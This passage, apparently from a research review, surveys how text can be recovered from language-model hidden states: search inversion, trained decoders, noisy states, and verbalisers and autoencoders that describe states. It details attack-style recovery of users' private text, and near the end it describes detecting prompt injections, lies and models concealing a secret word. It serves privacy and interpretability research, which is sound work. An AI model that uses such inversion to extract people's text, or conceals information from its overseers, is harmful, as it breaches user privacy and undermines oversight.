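An algorithm given only the last state can't check its guess for "The" until it has also guessed the other four words. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁵ possible five-token texts, and testing a billion per second would take around a billion years. If a language model ranked the texts so that likely ones were tested first, the example sentence, at 31 bits, would be found within about 2 billion guesses. A 100-token passage at 3 bits per token could still take up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, guesses. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for the last state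 to future work. Zhao and colleagues trained a decoder for this case, and it recovered only part of the text.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's exact words, so the same data-protection rules should apply. Their experiments support this for systems that keep the states at all positions. They don't show that someone could recover a long text from a system that keeps only the state at the last position.

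### A slower search that can detect its own errors

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, prompted by *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, looks more closely at how such searches fail. It also works from left to right with a state for every position, taken from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. SipIt keeps checking real tokens during its search, whereas this method first optimises a free vector in place of the unknown token's embedding. When the search stops, it tests the nearest real tokens in order of distance and chooses the first one that reproduces the state.

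The texts were 10-token passages from web pages. With up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates per position, the method recovered 66.9% of passages exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. The paper attributes the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but in its own tests, doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84%. With 10,000 candidates, the method also tries up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary at a position, so the final stage comes closer to brute force.

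Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie in a crowded region, where a slightly inaccurate vector can be closer to the wrong token's embedding. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover because their embeddings are farther from others. By contrast, when a language model guesses missing text, common words are easier than names, digits and technical terms.

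On the same 100 passages, the slower setting recovered 96%, while SipIt recovered all of them and was about 47 times as fast. One advantage of the optimised-vector method is that its failures are easy to detect. After a wrong token, the recomputed states no longer match the given ones, and the mismatch grows at later positions. By the end of a passage, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones, so an attacker who hasn't seen the original text can still tell whether a recovery worked.

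### Recovery from noisy states

Text can sometimes be recovered from inaccurate hidden states. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) added Gaussian noise to a model's states for 64 web texts of up to 256 tokens, then searched for the text whose states best matched the noisy ones. The search optimised all the tokens together instead of from left to right.

In the lower layers of OPT-350m and BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions), recovery was nearly perfect even when the correlation between the noisy and original states was only 0.3. By the paper's formula, the noise at that level has about ten times the power of the signal. Recovery from GPT-2 was much worse, though still far better than chance. Neither model width nor vocabulary size explained the differences.

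Recovery was harder from deeper layers. For one text, without added noise, the search made no errors with BERT's lowest layer but got 15% of tokens wrong with the deepest layer tested. Adding a little noise reduced that error rate to 6%, so some of the errors must have come from the search rather than from missing information.

This robustness to noise is possible because each state has to identify only about one token. By Shannon's formula, a 768-number BERT state could still carry about 52 bits at this noise level, and choosing one token from BERT's vocabulary takes at most 15 bits. If a single state had to encode the whole text at the same noise level, 52 bits would be enough for only about 13 to 17 tokens of prose.

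## How much text has been decoded from one natural hidden state?

The figure of half of a 16-token passage comes from Rep2Text, the most detailed attempt to recover a text from its last state alone. Zhao and colleagues ran ordinary language models on short Wikipedia passages and kept only the last token's hidden state after a chosen layer. They then trained adapters to convert this state into input vectors for a frozen decoder. Each adapter was trained on 640,000 passages and tested on 1,000 others.

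For a 16-token passage, the adapter produces 16 input vectors. Together these contain no more information about the passage than the single state, but recovery improved as the number of vectors rose from 1 to 16, then got worse at 32. The decoder also receives a written instruction to reveal the original text as exactly as possible, then generates the text freely.

### Recovery by model and length

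Their main measure, ROUGE-1, scores word overlap from 0 to 1, ignoring word order. BERTScore compares contextual vectors that another model produces for the words, so a paraphrase can also score well. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well the output preserved the topic and the entities (people, places and organisations). Its ratings on both were slightly higher than those of a panel of five human raters.

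The table gives results for 16-token passages at each model's best layer, always with Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder.

| Model that read the text | Best layer | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

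Across all combinations of models and decoders, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. Scores for individual passages varied far more, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2, and the decoder reproduced some passages word for word. Gemma's states gave the best word overlap but the worst scores for entities and topic.

A larger decoder did not help. Llama-3.2-3B reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.52 with states from Mistral's layer 10, and Qwen-2.5-72B reached 0.51. The decoder also didn't need to match the model that had read the text.

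Recovery fell as passages got longer. The tests used the 8B Llama model as both reader and decoder for passages of up to 64 tokens, and the 3B model for the two longest lengths. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

| Tokens in the passage | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
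| 64 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The change of model matters little here, since the 3B model scored 0.46 at 16 tokens.

ROUGE-1 counts matches on common words such as "the" and "of", which any two long English passages share, so the 30% in the last row does not mean that 77 of the 256 tokens were recovered. The much lower ROUGE-2 scores suggest that little of the phrasing survives at this length. The topic score is better evidence that some information about the passage survives.

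### Which layer works best?

The best layer to decode from can differ between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 was 0.46 at layer 5, 0.48 at layers 10 and 15, and 0.40 at layer 30. Sentence structure was easiest to recover at layer 10 and entities at layer 15, while the topic score hardly changed between layers 10 and 20. Mistral's scores were also highest near the middle. Gemma's score rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26, close to its output.

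### When the structure survives and the facts change

One of the 32-token passages opens an article about the year 1825 in Wales. The decoder reproduced it almost perfectly but wrote 1840 instead of 1825 both times, and its output still scored 0.91 on ROUGE-1. It also turned a list of shipwrecks in September 1842 into one for January 1840, and a page listing people called Rob James into one listing people called Mark Jones.

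Such errors are easy to explain if the decoder fills gaps from its knowledge of language. Wikipedia's articles about years in Wales all begin in nearly the same way. If the state conveys that the text is one of these articles, the decoder can supply most of the words itself, and ROUGE-1 counts them all as recovered. For example, if a state conveyed only that a harbour froze in winter, a decoder might write "The harbour froze in January" when the original said "The harbour froze in February". Four of the five words would still match.

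The word-overlap score can also be too low. For a biography of Alessandro Guiccioli, who was born in March 1843 and died in October 1922, the decoder produced text about a Gustave de Beaumont, who was born in March 1840 and died in March 1921. ROUGE-1 was only 0.09, although the output was the right kind of article and had nearly the right dates.

### Clinical notes and vec2text

Zhao and colleagues also tested Rep2Text on one-sentence summaries of clinical notes, a kind of text they had not trained it on. They compared it with vec2text, which had recovered most 32-token passages from sentence embeddings. For this test, they retrained vec2text to work from last-token states instead. Both methods could output up to 32 tokens. The table shows the results for Mistral's states.

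| Method | ROUGE-1, Wikipedia | Topic, Wikipedia | ROUGE-1, clinical | Topic, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Text | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Vec2text, first guess | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Vec2text, 50 corrections | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Rep2Text and vec2text performed similarly on Wikipedia, though vec2text's first guess had a slightly higher ROUGE-1 with Llama-3.1-8B's states. Rep2Text did much better than vec2text on clinical text, but it still got many specifics wrong. Its entity score fell from 0.66 to 0.48, and one output included an implausible body mass index.

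The corrections made no difference, though they had been essential to vec2text's success with sentence embeddings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a last-token state may give the corrector less useful feedback about its guess. They doubt that decoder size explains Rep2Text's advantage on clinical text, because small decoders did as well as large ones in their system. However, even their smallest decoder had about 3 billion parameters, compared with 222 million for the T5-base model in vec2text.

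### Mismatched and reversed text

To test how well the decoder could do without information from the state, Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter on states paired with unrelated passages. They trained another adapter to produce the right passage with its words in reverse order. All the tests used 16-token passages, with states taken from Mistral-7B and decoded by Llama-3.2-3B. Token F1 measures the overlap in tokens.

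| Text paired with each state | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Its own passage | 0.477 | 0.782 |
| Its own passage, reversed | 0.423 | 0.738 |
| An unrelated passage | 0.091 | 0.396 |

Fluency alone therefore recovers very little. The last row also shows that a BERTScore of 0.4 can mean no recovery. Zhao and colleagues point out that the score of 0.63 for 256-token passages is well above 0.4, but this baseline comes from 16-token passages and could be higher for longer ones.

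The reversed text is harder for a decoder to guess from ordinary usage. For the example sentence, the decoder would have to write "March in froze harbour The". Recovery fell only slightly, so most of it can't depend on continuing familiar phrases in their normal order, though knowing which words tend to occur together would still help.

Neither control shows whether the state encodes the exact wording or only the topic. A mismatched state gives the decoder no information about either, so the experiment shows only that the output depends on the state. A stricter control would give the decoder a short description of the passage, such as "opening of an article about a year in Wales", and measure how much of the wording it could produce from that.

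### An estimate in bits

The concept of usable information offers a way to subtract what the decoder already knows. It comes from Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family of decoders and compare the lowest cross-entropy any of them can reach without and with the vector:

usable information = H(text) − H(text | state)

The amount of text decoded depends on the family of decoders. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, for instance, that decrypting a message increases its usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but little that a given decoder can use.

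Zhao and colleagues report the training losses needed for a rough estimate. The loss was 3.078 per token with mismatched states and 1.329 with the right ones. Assuming that these are in natural-log units, as is usual, dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits:

(3.078 − 1.329) / 0.693 ≈ 2.5 bits per token

For 16 tokens, that is about 40 bits. Without a useful state, the passages had 16 × 3.078 / 0.693 ≈ 71 bits of cross-entropy, so the state supplied a little over half. The remaining 31 bits equal the total for "The harbour froze in March" in the earlier example.

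The method of training complicates this estimate. Zhao and colleagues used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct token at about 92.5% and spreads the other 7.5% over the whole vocabulary. With Llama 3's vocabulary, even a perfect decoder would then have a loss of

−0.925 × ln(0.925) − 0.075 × ln(0.075 / 128,256) ≈ 1.15

The reported losses are probably plain cross-entropy. If they included smoothing, a value of 1.329 would mean that the decoder was nearly perfect when given the correct earlier tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a token F1 of 0.477.

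They also come from the training passages, and the decoder may do worse on new ones, so 40 bits could be too high for unseen text. A better decoder might extract more, but the estimate can't exceed 71 bits because the passages contain no more than that. A state at the end of a longer passage might have more usable information, but Zhao and colleagues give no comparable losses for other lengths.

### Other decoders and other texts

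Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025) trained decoders on 8.8 million web passages and tested them on short fragments of factual text. This section also covers the one-step decoder that Nazir and colleagues built to recover hidden prompts, because it works from the final state after a linear transformation. The table compares BLEU scores out of 100.

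| Work | State | Decoder | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | Qwen-2.5-14B | Wikipedia, up to 32 tokens | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 15 | T5-base | Factual fragments | 13 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 15 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual fragments | 6 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, last layer | T5-base | Instructions | 59 |
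| Nazir and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, last layer | T5-base | Requests for code | 45 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, last layer | T5-base | Requests to an AI assistant | 23 |

Rep2Text and Li and colleagues' better decoder give closely matching results and make the same kind of mistake. For a fragment about a release in the United States on May 2, 2003, the T5-base decoder kept the country and the year but changed the date to September 23. It also replaced Pizza Hut Park, a stadium in Texas, with the Emirates Stadium.

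Nazir and colleagues' decoder did much better, reproducing 27% of the instructions exactly, partly because the test instructions came from the same collection as the training data. On text from other collections, it exactly reproduced 9% of requests for code and 4% of requests to an assistant.

This decoder also had far more training. Nazir and colleagues used a collection from *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which assembled 2.33 million instructions and used up to 64 tokens of each. The decoder went through the collection 100 times, or about 230 million examples, while the Rep2Text adapter went through 640,000 passages three times, or about 1.9 million examples. Because the models and texts differ too, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to training.

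To look for traces of individual words, Morris and colleagues also replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities later in the text between the original and edited versions. The main predictions soon became almost identical, but small differences remained, mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The word therefore still affects the final state, but this doesn't establish that a decoder could identify it.

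Recovery also declines with length in Mamba. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that ROUGE fell sharply as texts grew from 4 to 256 tokens for a 130-million-parameter model, with a separate decoder for each length. However, Mamba's hidden state is its only memory of the text, so it needs to preserve earlier words more than a transformer's last state does.

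Another approach is to look for any text that would produce a similar state. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such texts for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. With the average state subtracted, the closest state in each generated text had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the target, or 0.87 when they kept the best of 64 attempts. The generated texts were as fluent as the originals.

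A close match doesn't imply the same wording, and the training did not reward matching the wording. A cosine of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the target's squared length (1 − 0.87² ≈ 0.24) unaccounted for, which could easily include differences in names and dates.

### Why a failed decoder sets no upper limit

The clearest evidence that the decoder can cause a failure comes from AVPO, a later decoder by some of the Rep2Text researchers. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained it on texts of up to 64 tokens, including news, scientific writing and chat messages. A separate model then answered questions using only AVPO's reconstruction.

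They first trained the decoder to reproduce the text, then gave it several rounds of preference training. In each round, the decoder wrote eight reconstructions for every state and learned to favour those that led to better answers and preserved more names and numbers. With Qwen3-4B decoding states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores rose from 0.35 to 0.63 on questions about the gist and from 0.43 to 0.62 on questions about details. The states did not change, so the original decoder had missed information they contained.

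The gain may be smaller than it looks. The same model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers in training and in the final test. The reconstructions also grew from an average of 29 words to 48, which gave them more chances to include an answer, and over a third became highly repetitive. In a smaller experiment with one round of training, answers improved but the overlap in names and numbers did not.

Preference training also made the decoder lose information it had previously recovered. On one-sentence clinical summaries, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decoding its own states, the answering model gave the patient's sex correctly 96% of the time before preference training and 70% afterwards, the same as it scored with no text. Someone who tested only the later decoder might have concluded that the state did not encode the patient's sex.

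Names were much harder to recover. The answers gave the right name in none of the cases before preference training and in 3% afterwards. The names may be absent from the state, or a decoder trained on more clinical text might recover them.

AVPO's best results for Llama came from layer 31, close to the output, whereas Rep2Text did best at layers 10 to 15. The two systems differ in their adapters, texts and measures, and AVPO used the instruction-tuned version of the model. It isn't clear which of these differences is responsible. Still, if one system's results decline in later layers, that doesn't prove that the model has erased the text.

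The same caution applies to the finding that larger decoders did not help Rep2Text. They all received the state through the same kind of adapter, which may have limited recovery. Recovery was also still improving with more training data. Doubling the training set to 640,000 passages raised token F1 from 0.477 to 0.505, and training the decoder as well, with another 960,000 passages, added 0.03 to ROUGE-1.

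The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the exact hidden state determines the whole text in principle, even when a decoder recovers little of it.

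## Why does a natural state yield less text than an optimised vector, and which positions yield more?

An optimised vector and a natural hidden state from the same model have the same width. The optimised vector yields more than a thousand tokens and the natural state yields half of a 16-token passage, so the difference must come from how the two vectors arise and how researchers decode them.

### Four differences between the two cases

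| Factor | Optimised vector | Natural state | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of vector | Any vector that works | The one state the model computes | Indirect |
| Loss | Every token of the passage | The next token at each position | Tested in purpose-built encoders |
| Layers | Enters before the first layer | Comes from one layer | Tested for optimised vectors only |
| Fit to the text | A new search for each passage | One decoder for all passages | Tested for both |

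An optimised vector yields much more text than a natural state because the optimiser is free to choose it. Each vector makes the decoder produce only one text, and a typical optimised vector picks out one passage among about 10^1,322. On average, then, at most one vector in 10^1,322 produces a given passage. A natural state that was not fitted to the decoder has practically no chance of producing that passage. An adapter can help only if some general rule relates natural states to vectors that produce the right passages.

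Tarasov and colleagues tried to make the search more like ordinary reading by adding a term that pulled the model's hidden states towards those it has when it processes the uncompressed text. This helped in only some model families.

The search minimises a loss on every token of the passage, whereas ordinary training rewards a state only for helping to predict later tokens, so it doesn't reward reproducing earlier text unless that text repeats. The loss can matter a lot even when the vector's width is fixed. Only the version of SONAR trained to copy came close to preserving the wording. But SONAR is a purpose-built encoder, so this result may not apply to an ordinary model's states.

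An optimised vector needs many layers to unpack it fully, but the adapter of Zhao and colleagues also lets a natural state use every layer of the decoder, so the two differ less in available layers than they appear to. A state from one layer may still lack information that the model has at other layers of the same position, but this is conjecture because their experiments compare layers one at a time and never combine them.

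Fitting each text separately makes a very large difference, as we saw when the shared subspace failed on new passages. For natural states, Zhao and colleagues improved results on all eight of their measures by increasing the adapter's training data from 10,000 to 640,000 passages, though the gains were levelling off by the end.

Trained compressors fall between the two cases. They are trained to reconstruct text, and their vectors enter the decoder at the first layer, but they must work on new texts. Their best lossless rate is around ten tokens per vector, or 30 to 40 bits at the usual rate for prose. The rough estimate for a natural state after 16 tokens was also about 40 bits. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, and because attackers recovered 32-token passages from sentence embeddings by re-embedding their guesses. Even so, most of the two-hundredfold gap seems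 to be between vectors optimised for a single text and those from any method that must generalise, while the gap between trained vectors and natural states looks much smaller.

### Looking up earlier words

A natural state doesn't need to contain the passage because the model can use attention to read earlier positions. Suppose the example sentence continues "The harbour froze in March, so the" and the next word is "ships". At the last "the", the model can attend to the position of "harbour" and use the information there. A second copy of "harbour" in the state at "March" would add nothing, and it would take up room that could hold information for predicting the comma. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to make such copies.

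Zhao and colleagues describe the last-token state as an information bottleneck because training optimises it for next-token prediction. That description is accurate for the next token but less so for the rest of the text, which the model can predict without relying on that one state.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of lookup in GPT-2 Small. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they traced how the model completes prompts like "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is" and found a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads copy the sentiment of "great" and "loved" to the second "movie", and others, at the final position, read from all three words. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activity at the adjective and the verb with activity from a review of the opposite sentiment, the prediction flipped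 in 97% of cases.

The gist tokens of Mu and colleagues come closer to testing the explanation, because their attention mask stops later tokens from looking back at the prompt. Their results show that training without this lookup can make a model concentrate information at one position. But gist models remained poor at exact recall, so the lookup can't be the only reason single-pass vectors encode so little text.

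Attention makes it unnecessary to copy earlier words into a state, but a model might still keep some of them there as a by-product of other computations. Decoders recover half of a passage, so a good deal of the text does remain.

### Information for later tokens

If a state served only to predict the next token, it should contain little about the tokens after that. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was early work on predicting later tokens from a single hidden state. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a state might contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes features at one position that are useful only at later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token happen to help with later tokens too.

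Both are compatible with the lookup explanation, because training encourages a state to hold any information that later positions can use. They rule out only the simplest version, in which each state is used for a single prediction. Capacity depends on how much information about later text a state contains.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts and tried to decode each next paragraph from the model's states at the blank line before it. In one method, they gave the same model a prompt containing only a start marker and a blank line, replaced the blank line's states at every layer with the saved ones, and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the outputs of the last 12 layers, then used SONAR's decoder to turn the predicted vector into text.

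For comparison, the model also generated paragraphs with no information, with the first few tokens of the real paragraph, or with the full context. The table gives the average similarity between embeddings of the generated and real paragraphs, and two ratings by GPT-4o-mini.

| Information available | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
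| None | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| States mapped to a SONAR vector | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The states were thus about as useful as seeing five tokens of the next paragraph. When the original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the SONAR method produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the transplant produced a template with blanks for the year, place and field.

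This is little for the amount of data involved. The transplant carries 28 states of 3,072 numbers each, about 86,000 numbers, whereas Kuratov and colleagues reproduced 1,024 tokens from a single input vector of that width in the base version of the model. The tasks differ, because the next paragraph hasn't been written yet and even the full context doesn't determine it. The subject scores may also overstate how much the model has planned. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a topic, so a decoder that extracted only the topic of the text so far would often get the next subject right.

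Pochinkov and colleagues controlled for this with Gemma-2-9B, using 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics. They transplanted the states from each token near the paragraph break and measured how similar the model's output was to the second paragraph. The similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The last figure is weak evidence of planning, because by then the model has already processed the start of the second paragraph.

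In one pair, a paragraph on blockchain came before one on Mayan architecture. The similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell from about 0.5 before the break to between 0.2 and 0.3 at the break. By this measure, the state at a paragraph break contains more information about the text to come than about the text just finished. However, a transplant shows only what the model is likely to write next, so the state might also contain information about the first paragraph that doesn't affect the continuation.

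The blank line itself seems to cause part of the change. When the researchers replaced the token five positions before the real break with a blank line, similarity to the second paragraph reached 0.45. They conclude that a blank line can sometimes trigger planning, but not in general. They also combined lower-layer states from one prompt with upper-layer states from another, and found that layers at 60% to 80% of the model's depth had the most influence on the next topic.

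A state contains even less detail about text further ahead. A linear map decoded outlines of whole replies from the states at the start of each reply. Of these outlines, 54% matched at least the reply's general subject area, and only 24% shared even minimal detail with the real outline.

### Do summaries gather at punctuation?

Tigges and colleagues found that commas and full stops hold some of the information models look up. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories. In one, John loves parties and Mark hates them, and the model has to say how John feels about an invitation. They then replaced the model's internal representations of parts of the story with those of their opposites, kept its attention weights fixed, and measured how much its preference for the right answer fell.

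Replacing the values at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing the values at the commas alone reduced it by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the words. When the researchers added irrelevant text after each statement, the model relied more on the full stop that ended it. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the preceding words with no added text, and 1.15 times with 22 added tokens.

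A similar effect appeared in real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the direction that represents sentiment from every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half that drop, lowering accuracy to 82%.

Whether a review is positive or negative is about one bit of information, so a comma that summarises sentiment need not contain any of the wording. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested for the wording directly. They combined one token's states from all layers into a single vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Their score for token i is the loss on that text:

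Cᵢ = −log P(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector. A low score means that the decoder reconstructs the text well. On Wikipedia passages, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. This held in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

Next-token prediction may explain the difference. Almost any noun can follow "the", so the model needs the topic and recent context to choose one. The token after a noun is often a common word that depends mainly on grammar. The state at a noun also has to represent the noun itself, which the score doesn't count. Neither explanation has been tested, and a lower loss doesn't mean that a whole passage can be recovered.

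Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed common function words and punctuation from the models' input. On MMLU, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5% without the function words and to 41.9% without punctuation. This is weak evidence that those positions store context, because deleting words also makes sentences unusual and sometimes ambiguous. The effect also wasn't entirely consistent, since the same model scored 38.8% with articles and 38.9% without them on a test with long documents.

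Other results differ sharply between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At one layer, they set to zero either the states of full stops and question marks or all the other states. The punctuation states are necessary if accuracy collapses in the first case, and sufficient if it stays high in the second.

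| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In the last five layers of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough. This is expected because the question mark ends the prompt and the model has to answer from there. The first full stop is a better test of summaries. Chauhan and colleagues replaced its state with one from a different puzzle, then asked about the other puzzle's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the other puzzle rose from about 20% to 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20% afterwards. GPT-2's share also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma's barely changed.

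In some models, the state at a full stop therefore accumulates information about the sentence, but perhaps only at certain layers. Always decoding the state at a full stop could work well for one model and poorly for another.

### Choosing positions to describe

Position also matters for verbalisers, language models that take a hidden state and describe it in text. In September 2026, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues generated 4.7 million such descriptions for *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They covered every position of the conversations in four datasets, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two datasets contain prompt injections, texts that try to give a model new instructions. The other two contain lies and conversations with models that conceal a secret word. Another model judged whether each description was about the threat, meaning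 the injection, lie or secret word.

Relevant descriptions clustered around the text they described. In OpenPromptInjection, one of the injection datasets, they were 13 to 66 times as common inside the injected instruction as outside it. This fits the lookup explanation, since most states outside the instruction gave no relevant description of it, even though it was conspicuous and in the same message. But some of those states come before the injection, so they could not reflect it.

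The researchers then looked for ways to choose positions in advance. They tried 13 signals from the model's computation, such as the uncertainty of its next-token prediction or the size of its state. They also trained a simple ranker that uses only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belongs to the user's message or to the markers between messages. The ranker beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 model-dataset combinations.

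The next table shows how often describing 5% of positions produced at least one relevant description, as a share of the success rate from describing every position.

| Dataset | Positions chosen by the ranker | Positions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | – |

Tensor Trust, the other injection dataset, is uninformative here because 68% to 86% of all its descriptions counted as relevant. The ranker also succeeds partly because each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation and the ranker trained on examples from the same dataset.

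The best combination of two signals ranked the markers between the last message and the reply as more promising than the message text in most models on three datasets, but less promising on Liars' Bench. The opening token and some delimiters are poor choices because a few very large numbers dominate the state there regardless of the text. On Liars' Bench and three of the four secret-word models, the strongest single signal ranked such a position first in every conversation, and the description of that position was never relevant.

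Torrielli and colleagues measured relevance to a threat, not how much text a state contains. For example, a state might yield the word "injection" but none of the instruction's wording. Razzhigaev and colleagues come closer to measuring the amount of text, but they combined the states from all layers, whereas a verbaliser here reads a single state.

### What fits into an inspection slot

Researchers often get a description of a hidden state by putting it into a prompt in place of one token's embedding, next to an instruction to describe it. The packing experiments show that a single input vector of the same width can make a frozen model write hundreds of tokens, so width alone doesn't explain a short description.

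The slot doesn't have to come first in the prompt either, since preceding text made little difference to the information gain in SmolLM2-1.7B.

The length of the description can be a tighter limit. The verbalisers in the September 2026 study wrote 130 tokens on average and at most 150. At 3 to 4 bits per token, 150 tokens of ordinary prose carry 450 to 600 bits, while an optimised vector in Llama-3.1-8B gives an information gain of about 4,400 bits.

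A slot can carry hundreds of tokens and still be hard to use. Zhao and colleagues, for example, recovered more text by spreading one state over 16 slots. Optimised vectors also have to be very precise, and there is no reason to expect a natural state to match the code that a particular decoder can unpack.

The argument is weaker when researchers insert the state at a middle layer. It then skips the early layers, where later positions get most of their information from an optimised vector. The capacity figures apply to vectors inserted at the bottom of the model, and a vector inserted higher up could carry less.

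## What may be concluded from a model's description of one hidden state?

Some verbalisers need no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert the state at a text's last token into a new prompt, such as "What is the name of the city?", and let a language model answer. Li and colleagues explain that this assumes a model can already interpret its own states. Interpreting another model's states first requires a trained map between the two models.

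A model's description of a hidden state can be fluent without reflecting that state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode the inserted information. For example, a model that has just written "frozen" might continue with "lake" even if the state came from a text about a harbour.

### Trained verbalisers

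LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. The training examples come from conversations with a known property, such as an assistant instructed to talk about quantum mechanics. The version that Li and colleagues tested receives the states at every position of a text, so its results don't show what a single state contains.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added classification tasks and a task in which the model predicts the text around the states it receives. In one demonstration, they trained a model to play the word game Taboo with the secret word "tree", and their oracle identified the word from the model's states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that such answers are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a state and answer from that text alone.

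Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a version developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it.
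2. The reconstructor reads only the description and computes a vector that should match the original state.

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between the two vectors. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small distance. Training was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each state. The instructions for these summaries required the last item to describe the very end of the text.

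### What the reconstruction score measures

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original state, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average state, and E denotes an average over many states. If predicting the average state gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first round of training on summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

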